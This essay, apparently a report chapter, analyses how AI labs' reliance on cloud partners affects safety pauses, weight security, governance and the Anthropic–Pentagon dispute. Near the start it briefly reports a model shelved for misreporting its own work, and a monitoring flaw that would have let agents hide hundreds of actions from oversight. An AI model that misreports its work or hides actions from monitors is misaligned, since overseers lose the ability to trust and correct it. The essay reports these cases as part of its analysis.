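Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a smaller commercial sacrifice than it seems. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, added two smaller models the week before and expected to release others soon, so its partners still had new models to sell. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so customers as well as safety staff would have wanted these faults fixed, although Jain did speak of a "trade-off" with safety.

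It is hard to judge whether OpenAI resumed training too early. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

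### Anthropic's pauses without a pledge

In August, Anthropic took a different position, saying that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted cyber tests by outside parties.

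Anthropic still stopped some work after dropping its general pledge, but these measures were narrower than halting a whole model. Stopping outside tests is also a mixed sign, because it prevents accidents during the tests but can delay the discovery of a danger.

### What a pause costs when the compute bill is fixed

A lab that owes its suppliers fixed payments cannot save money by leaving its chips idle during a pause, as it could if it paid only for what it used:

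cost of a pause = sales lost − rent saved − value of other work on the chips

Suppose Halyard, the imaginary lab, rents its training chips for $100 million a week, and a two-week pause loses it $150 million a week in sales of a new model. If Halyard pays only for the chips it uses, it loses $300 million in sales but saves $200 million in rent, so the pause costs $100 million. Under a fixed contract, it still owes the rent, so the pause costs $300 million. If it can use the chips during the pause for safety tests and smaller experiments worth $80 million, the cost falls to $220 million. Either way, the fixed contract makes the pause more than twice as expensive, but a lab with several billion dollars in the bank can still afford it.

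OpenAI reduced the burden of its August pause by continuing smaller runs and moving safety research to its secure systems first. Some safety measures, however, keep using resources after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A cloud company can sell that extra computing power, so it has little reason to oppose this kind of safety measure. When chips are scarce, though, the lab has to take them from its research or products.

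OpenAI kept expanding during its slowdown. It announced in *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter issue about the slowdown, that it had also joined a data-centre project of about eight gigawatts in Ohio. The more capacity a lab agrees to pay for in advance, the more a later pause of the same length will cost it.

### Telling partners, rivals and public pressure apart

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab hurried for a partner or to keep up with a rival, as in the two versions of the first Halyard example. They also cannot easily tell whether a lab that pauses is worried about the model or about an investigation.

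Public pressure is a serious alternative explanation for OpenAI's restraint. Each of its pauses followed an incident, officials were calling for stronger oversight, and California's attorney general was investigating. OpenAI might not have accepted the same costs without outside scrutiny. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of independent judgement, because OpenAI found the faults in its own tests, not through a public accident, although the company was already under heavy scrutiny.

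Comparing OpenAI with labs that own their data centres can help separate the effects of dependence from those of competition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Meta runs its own data centres, so it had less reason than OpenAI to fear a cloud supplier. If dependence were the main cause of haste, OpenAI should have hurried more than Meta. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, particularly since OpenAI had just had an accident, but the contrast shows that a lab can favour speed without pressure from a partner.

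Internal documents would be much better evidence:

| Possible cause | Documents that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Dependence on a partner | A message that ties chips, funding or contract terms to a release; minutes in which directors discuss how a partner would react |
| Competition | Forecasts of customers lost to a particular rival; a release plan that managers moved forward after a rival's launch |
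| Public or government pressure | Letters from officials dated before the decision; legal advice about an investigation; plans for handling the press |

The dates on these documents would matter as much as their contents. If Anthropic's managers drafted the new policy before any partner raised the subject, a later message from Amazon could not have caused the change. Early drafts of the policy and the proposal to the board would show whether they did. For OpenAI, the most useful records would be the Safety and Security Committee's minutes from August and September, which would show whether the committee ordered anything or managers told it what they had already decided.

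A single document might also show several causes. Suppose a paper for Halyard's board estimates that a three-month delay would cost the company $900 million in sales lost to rivals and $100 million in funding from a partner. Competition would then account for most of the expected loss. But the directors might fear something the paper leaves out, such as lower priority for next-generation chips, so investigators would also need to question them under oath.

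## Security gained and security lost by relying on cloud companies

Labs usually promise in their safety policies to protect their models from theft as well as to test them. A lab and its cloud partner mostly share an interest in preventing theft, and a large cloud company can protect models in many ways that a young lab cannot. But a lab that rents computing power puts its models on machines it doesn't own, in buildings where someone else chooses the staff.

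### Why stolen weights defeat safety governance

A safety committee can hold back a model only while the lab controls every copy of its weights, because the lab cannot recall a stolen copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate about 750 million words for $5,000, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which is harder for labs to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can remember it.

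A small lab could not by itself defend its weights against a determined state. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that the FBI director implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. Inflection, by comparison, had about 70 employees when Microsoft hired most of them. A defender also has to guard against every kind of attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. RAND listed 38 kinds, including stolen passwords, bribery and tampering with equipment before delivery.

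### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their answers to define five security levels (SLs). Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products and a cloud provider's data centre |
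| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | Guarded data centres, control over copies of the weights, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Protections built into hardware, encrypted computation, four layers |
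| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real attack by such a state.

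RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, a finding that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They argue that AI data centres need their own standard, one that lets researchers keep working productively.

Outsiders can't tell exactly which level each lab has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says labs don't disclose this and that some still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public promise. It also says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

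The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

### What a cloud company adds

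RAND found that organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. At the lower security levels, it advised them to rely on existing security products, because a company that builds its own is more likely to create new weaknesses than to fix old ones. Cloud companies also already have guards, locked buildings and entry records. They can spread the cost over thousands of customers, whereas a lab with its own building would pay for all of it.

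Custom hardware matters more at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the most sensitive points. A company that designs its own chips and data centres can redesign its servers, which a lab renting ordinary ones cannot do. Microsoft, for example, builds a component into its cloud servers that protects encryption keys in hardware, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report*.

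Cloud companies can also offer confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The hardware can also prove which program is running before the lab releases the decryption key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

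Large cloud providers have many more people to respond to an attack than AI labs do. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the work on its main security programme was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, far more than any lab could manage, though most of it went into Microsoft's own systems rather than into protecting any one customer.

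A cloud provider that serves many customers sees attacks on all of them. If a state's hackers try a new method on a bank, the provider can watch for it at a lab. Microsoft also notifies customers when it detects a state-backed attack on them.

### What a lab gives up

Each new provider means more copies of the weights. RAND warns that thieves can take a poorly protected copy even if the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive. Suppose Halyard, the imaginary lab, would have a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year if it guarded them alone, and a 2% chance if it kept them with one cloud company. If it uses three such companies and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. That is still lower than the risk of guarding the weights alone, but almost three times the risk with one provider.

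This conflicts with a lab's interest in having several suppliers. A second supplier provides reserve compute but also gives thieves another place to steal from.

The providers also share some risks. If all three use the same software and it has a serious flaw, a thief might get into any of them. Spreading the weights across companies does not reduce that danger. A break-in at one cloud company can also expose many of its customers at once.

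Relying on a cloud company also brings more people near the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a lab could not protect its weights unless it cut authorised access to a few dozen people, although others considered this unnecessary. A cloud company's technicians may have no permission to see the weights, but they work on the machines that hold them, and the lab did not hire them and cannot dismiss them.

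Some of them also work for a company that builds rival models and, as FTC staff found, may already see some of the lab's sensitive business information. A rival could learn a lot from a lab's weights about how the lab builds its models. The temptation to steal weights is weaker in some partnerships, however. Microsoft, for example, already has a licence to OpenAI's models and has no need to steal them.

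A strict security policy can make a lab more dependent on its cloud partner. If Halyard's policy allows it to run its best model only in data centres that meet SL4, and only one cloud company has any, Halyard cannot move that model elsewhere without breaking its own rules. A partner that invests heavily in security therefore protects the lab but also gains bargaining power over it.

### The Exchange Online breach

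Even a very large cloud provider can have serious security failures. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations through Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

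The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board, made up of government officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

The hackers had stolen a signing key, which a cloud service uses to sign the digital passes that its systems accept as proof of identity. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. Another flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, work on business and government accounts too. The hackers could have used it to enter essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, however careful the customer had been.

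The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed activity logs that Microsoft at the time provided only to customers who paid extra. When the review ended nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it had left an inaccurate explanation on its website for six months. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion, in which Russian intelligence accessed senior staff's emails. It later added that they had also accessed some of its source code.

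The board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. After a wave of attacks in 2009, Google redesigned its identity system so that it could check whether it had issued a pass. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys, so a single stolen key would have opened much less. The board attributed Microsoft's failures to a culture that gave security too low a priority, not to the company's size, and suggested that its leaders consider giving new features lower priority than security until security had improved substantially.

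The breach involved email, and the review does not mention stolen AI models. But a lab that stores its weights with a cloud company also relies on that company's systems to check who is asking for them. The review gives some reason to doubt that a mature partner will be more careful than a young lab, since Microsoft had put other priorities ahead of security.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Microsoft says that by April 2025 it had moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically, and had begun using confidential computing for the systems that sign passes. These changes directly address weaknesses the board identified. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

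Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that, by July 2026, sign-in checks that resist stolen passwords covered 99.97% of the company's users and devices. Three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and 12 had made significant progress, so most were still unfinished. Rob Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). He knew the 2023 failures well, but the detailed figures come from Microsoft. The board had recommended that the US government check the major providers' practices every year and publish the results, which would be better evidence than Microsoft's own figures.

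### The dispute over the providers' own staff

In 2025 Anthropic and one of its critics disagreed about whether the company's safety policy, the RSP, covered theft by its cloud providers. In the policy, Anthropic promised that its more capable models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed the attackers this covered, including criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees".

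The policy made exceptions for states that targeted Anthropic specifically and for about ten other groups with similar resources. Since May 2025 it had also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could ask for temporary access.

Oliver Habryka thought Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

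1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and did not exclude those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights sit in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive approved it, a team at one of the companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. It is extremely hard to protect a machine from people with that much access, so such a team could probably take the weights.

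Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in its cloud environments as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a message that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

A second defender of the policy, apparently Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, also considered the threat out of scope. He doubted the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve it. At the current level of AI, he worried mainly about terrorists, who would mostly be stopped by security against opportunistic attackers. Habryka answered that "insiders" naturally meant people who worked for Anthropic. He thought the broader reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people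 from the promise, when readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access.

Karnofsky then explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he meant people with permission to access the weights, and was unsure why the policy was worded differently. This left the scope of Anthropic's promise unclear. On his definition, most data-centre staff are not sophisticated insiders, so the promise covers theft by them. If physical access is enough to make someone a sophisticated insider, the promise excludes them and is much weaker than it looks. Karnofsky guessed that staff without permission would find it quite difficult to take the weights, while Habryka guessed that they could do it with an executive's help. Neither was confident, and Anthropic had good reason not to publish the details needed to tell who was right.

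Habryka's reading fits the wording better, because the policy lists "internal employees" separately from corporate spies. But even he saw only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Amazon and Google would also endanger the value of their large stakes in Anthropic. Habryka mainly objected that a policy should be accurate as written, and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, and Anthropic replaced that version of the policy in February 2026.

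Habryka was more worried, though less certain, about outside attackers. He published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's. The review board's findings give that suspicion some support, but they concern Microsoft's identity systems in 2023.

The dispute also shows a limit on Anthropic's governance. Its directors can adopt a security standard, but cloud companies have to carry out much of it. If one of those companies fell short and would not improve, the directors could enforce the standard only by taking Claude off that company's machines, and Anthropic would lose compute and sales. Nothing public suggests that the directors have faced this choice.

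### Which attackers a cloud company helps against

The ratings below compare a lab that uses a large, well-run cloud company with one that guards its own machines on a startup's budget.

| Attacker | Effect of relying on a cloud company |
|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunistic criminals | Clear help |
| Cybercrime syndicates | Probable help, but less with each extra copy of the weights |
| The lab's own employees | Little help, because the lab decides whom to trust |
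| The cloud company's employees and executives | A new risk, which confidential computing could reduce |
| State agencies in standard operations | Some help, if the provider has built the hardware protections |
| A state that makes the lab a top priority | Not enough help, and a large provider is itself a target |

A cloud company also does little to protect a lab's research ideas. As RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, these exist in documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. A thief with enough compute who learned how a lab trains its models could build a similar model without stealing the weights.

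Labs and cloud companies will probably both need a government's help to defend against the strongest states. RAND thought SL5 would likely require assistance from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

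A lab that has grown rich may gain less from its partners' security than a startup does. The Anthropic Direct plan could keep some copies of Claude away from the staff of companies that build rival models. But Anthropic would then have to take on, or buy elsewhere, much of the security work that Amazon and Google have spent years learning to do.

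## The case that partners stabilise labs and check founders

Partners may improve a lab's security, and defenders of these partnerships also argue that a partner's money and chips keep a lab from becoming desperate, and that a large company can restrain a founder when a small board cannot. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that people appointed to guard a company's mission behave more carefully when investors can remove them. If these arguments are right, some of the pressure that critics call hollowing out may make labs safer.

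### Money and capacity in a crisis

A lab that is about to run out of money will find it hard to delay a model. Suppose Halyard, the imaginary lab, has $3 billion and spends $500 million a month more than it earns. If a three-month safety delay also costs it $200 million a month in sales, it will have $900 million left, less than two months' spending. Its directors may then have to accept money from anyone who offers it. If a partner had invested $10 billion beforehand, Halyard would have $10.9 billion left, enough for almost 22 months.

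Google gave DeepMind this kind of protection for years. Anthropic also has money to spare. In June 2026 its cash equalled 80% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. But partners supplied only part of the money it raised, with about an eighth of the total coming from Amazon. Investors who don't rent out chips can also protect a lab from desperation, although they might have invested less if Anthropic had lacked a secure supply of compute.

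A partner can also reassure customers during a crisis. On the day OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced that it remained committed to the partnership and would keep supporting customers. Businesses that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft therefore had some reason to expect those models to keep working, whoever ran the lab.

The objection is that partners usually want long commitments in return. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing revealed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Suppose Halyard's partner invests the $10 billion only if Halyard buys more of the partner's cloud services, which raises the monthly shortfall from $500 million to $900 million. Halyard would still be much safer than it was without a partner, but after the same delay it would have $9.7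 billion, which would give its directors about 11 months instead of 22.

### Whether a partner can restrain a founder

A small board may depend on the chief executive for most of what it knows, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. A large partner has its own engineers and lawyers and can refuse to invest again. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that investors who provide so much capital would usually have some control or oversight of how a company uses it. A partner also has regulators to satisfy and a reputation to protect, so it may object to a reckless release.

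Microsoft and OpenAI tried a version of this check by setting up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before their public release. But in June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that they had. Here the large, regulated company bypassed the check, which shows that a partner may be no more careful than the lab, though the board may still have delayed or improved other releases.

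A cloud company could reserve the right to withdraw its chips from a lab it considered unsafe. This could stop a founder who had overruled his own safety committee, because the lab could not run its models without chips. But a cloud company with its own models could use the same right to harm a competitor, and the lab's directors might give way on other matters to keep the chips. The right would be harder to abuse if an independent body first had to confirm the danger.

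The main objection to the claim that partners restrain founders is that in 2023 Microsoft backed Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, against its board. Microsoft needed a stable supplier of good models, and Altman had been providing them. A partner has little reason to restrain a founder who makes it money by moving fast, though it has a strong reason to step in if the founder endangers its investment.

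### Why investors might need the power to remove guardians

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because a lab needs money, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can pay directors more when profits rise, but it cannot easily measure how well they have benefited humanity. Nobody can dismiss guardians who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", and use "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

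Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out Patagonia and Bosch because those companies have no outside investors, though mission-driven bodies control them. They also left out Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because the charitable bodies that control those companies want them to make money.

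Unilever, the consumer-goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It took charge of finance and operations but agreed that an independent board would protect the social mission and the brand. Nine of the board's 11 members chose their own successors. For about two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

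In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They objected to sales in occupied Palestinian territory. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law barred the licensee from stopping those sales while still selling in Israel. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and customers and investors sued.

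Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, according to Fried and Reiter, though the company also published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from Unilever's other problems.

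The directors did not stop the sales. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, settled and then sued again. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company. The new company introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new company's code of conduct.

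Fried and Reiter think something similar happened at OpenAI, where the directors fired Sam Altman at least partly for the sake of safety, but he returned and safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever later left. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may have had other motives. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had been able to replace the directors.

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. Guardians who know this will avoid decisions that most investors would strongly oppose. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention.

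But investors and guardians may disagree about whether the danger is real. Suppose Halyard's trustees want a delay that would cost investors $5 billion, which they estimate would spare the public $20 billion of harm. The investors doubt the estimate and would remove the trustees over any delay that cost more than $3 billion, so the trustees drop the plan. The kill switch has then prevented an expensive mistake if the danger was imaginary, but if it was real, the trustees have failed to use their power when the public most needed it.

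Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society is better off when investors can remove OpenAI's guardians. They mainly argue that guardians without a kill switch are a bad risk for investors.

### What three companies can show

Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. Both had a public crisis, but two cases are very little evidence. If such an arrangement had a 50% chance of ending in a crisis, both companies would have one a quarter of the time. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 20 years before it broke down. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is another reason to want more cases.

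Another explanation for the two crises is that the guardians had too little power. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from handing over the Israeli business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff after Microsoft offered them jobs. In both cases, a much larger company made the guardians' decision ineffective, as critics of dependence predict.

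A kill switch would probably have protected Unilever's shareholders, but it would not have ended the sales that the directors opposed. At best, it would have discouraged the directors from starting a fight that left the licensee stronger. The history of Ben & Jerry's is therefore good evidence that guardians can hurt investors, but weak evidence that a kill switch helps guardians achieve their mission.

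Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's kill switch was also untested, and that other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. So far, few founders seem to want such a structure. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati set one up at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

### Whether the paper still describes Anthropic

Fried and Reiter wrote their paper in May 2026, when investors could still override Anthropic's trust. They expected later funding rounds or a stock-market listing to shrink the founders' stake, making it harder for the founders to block the other investors.

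The November listing instead gave the founders a fixed 50.1% of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has passed to the founders and employees.

Investors also had a weaker check before the listing. Some board decisions needed the support of either a director elected by certain preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all directors. The trust could choose four of the seven directors (57%), so its directors could not make those decisions alone. Anthropic no longer has preferred shares, so this rule cannot work the same way now.

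Fried and Reiter's description of Anthropic is therefore out of date on the point that mattered most to them. Fear of removal may still keep the trustees careful, but the founders might not use an override as outside investors would. As shareholders, the founders would share in the investors' losses, but they might also remove trustees to protect their own jobs or plans.

In any case, the argument for a kill switch gives little support to the argument for partners. Amazon and Google had no votes under Anthropic's old rules either, and a lab could let its ordinary investors remove its guardians without depending on those investors for chips.

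### Partners in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 showed how partners behave when a lab's principles start to cost it money. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for foreign threats, and Anthropic sued.

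Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, according to The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit Against Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'* and Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute*. Amazon's and Google's roles are less clear. Digital Watch reports that they also filed briefs, but Briefly's *Tech industry rallies behind Anthropic in Pentagon fight* describes a brief from trade groups that represent Google, Microsoft and others.

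Outside court, some of the support was cautious. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes a letter of concern that did not name Anthropic, sent by a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026), groups representing Google and Apple asked President Trump to reconsider because the designation could harm the rest of the industry. A company could make that argument without agreeing that AI should stay out of surveillance or weapons.

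The partners probably helped Anthropic most by continuing to sell Claude. The AI Report says Google and Amazon confirmed that Anthropic's AI would remain commercially available. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's government contract at about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. Sales through the cloud companies made up almost half its revenue in the first six months of the year. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but the dispute would have been much harder to sustain if the cloud companies had dropped Claude.

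In private, some investors wanted a compromise. Fortune reports that the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution, and that some investors disliked Dario Amodei's hard line. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also met Amodei, but the meeting alone does not show whether Jassy urged him to give way or offered support.

Anthropic won in August. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

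Anthropic kept its main sales channels while it fought the government, which supports the claim that partners provide stability. But the dispute counts against the claim that restraining a founder makes a lab safer, because the founder was defending a limit on dangerous uses, and the investors who wanted him to soften his position might have weakened that limit. A legal paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which had more elaborate safety governance but did not visibly resist the government's demands. The paper attributes Anthropic's resistance more to its leader than to its structure.

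The partners' own military work is another reason to doubt that they shared Anthropic's principles. In 2018 Google declined to renew a contract to analyse drone surveillance for the US military after its employees objected, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to another report by Fortune (2026). The partners may have supported Anthropic more to protect their investments, sales and government contracts than out of shared principle.

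### When a partner's interests match safety

A partner gains financially from a safety delay when:

chance of an accident avoided × partner's own loss from the accident > partner's income lost through the delay

Suppose a delay would cost Halyard's partner $100 million in fees and would remove a 1% chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost the partner $20 billion in lost customers and share value, the delay saves it $200 million on average, so it should support the delay. If the accident would cost the partner only $5 billion, the delay saves it $50 million on average, so it does better by opposing the delay. The partner still does better by opposing it even if the accident would also cost the public $500 billion and the delay would therefore save the public $5 billion on average.

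| Danger | Who would bear most of the loss | Partner's likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal the model's weights | The lab, its partner and the public | Strong support for prevention |
| The model damages customers' data | The partner's customers, and then the partner | Strong support for a fix |
| The model helps someone build a biological weapon | The public | Some support, if people would blame the partner |
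| Labs release models too fast because they are racing | The public, over many years | Little support for slowing down |

Partners are therefore most useful as a check on faults that their own customers would notice. They are a weaker check on harm to outsiders, especially if nobody could trace the harm to a particular model. They are also a poor check on the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. A disaster that bankrupted the partner would cause it the same financial loss whether or not it also killed millions of people, although its executives would presumably care about the deaths.

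A government could make partners care more about harm by requiring them to pay for some of it. In the example with a $5 billion loss, the partner would favour the delay if the law made it liable for more than another $5 billion. But this would work only if the partner could influence the release, so it might also give a cloud company a reason to demand more control over the lab.
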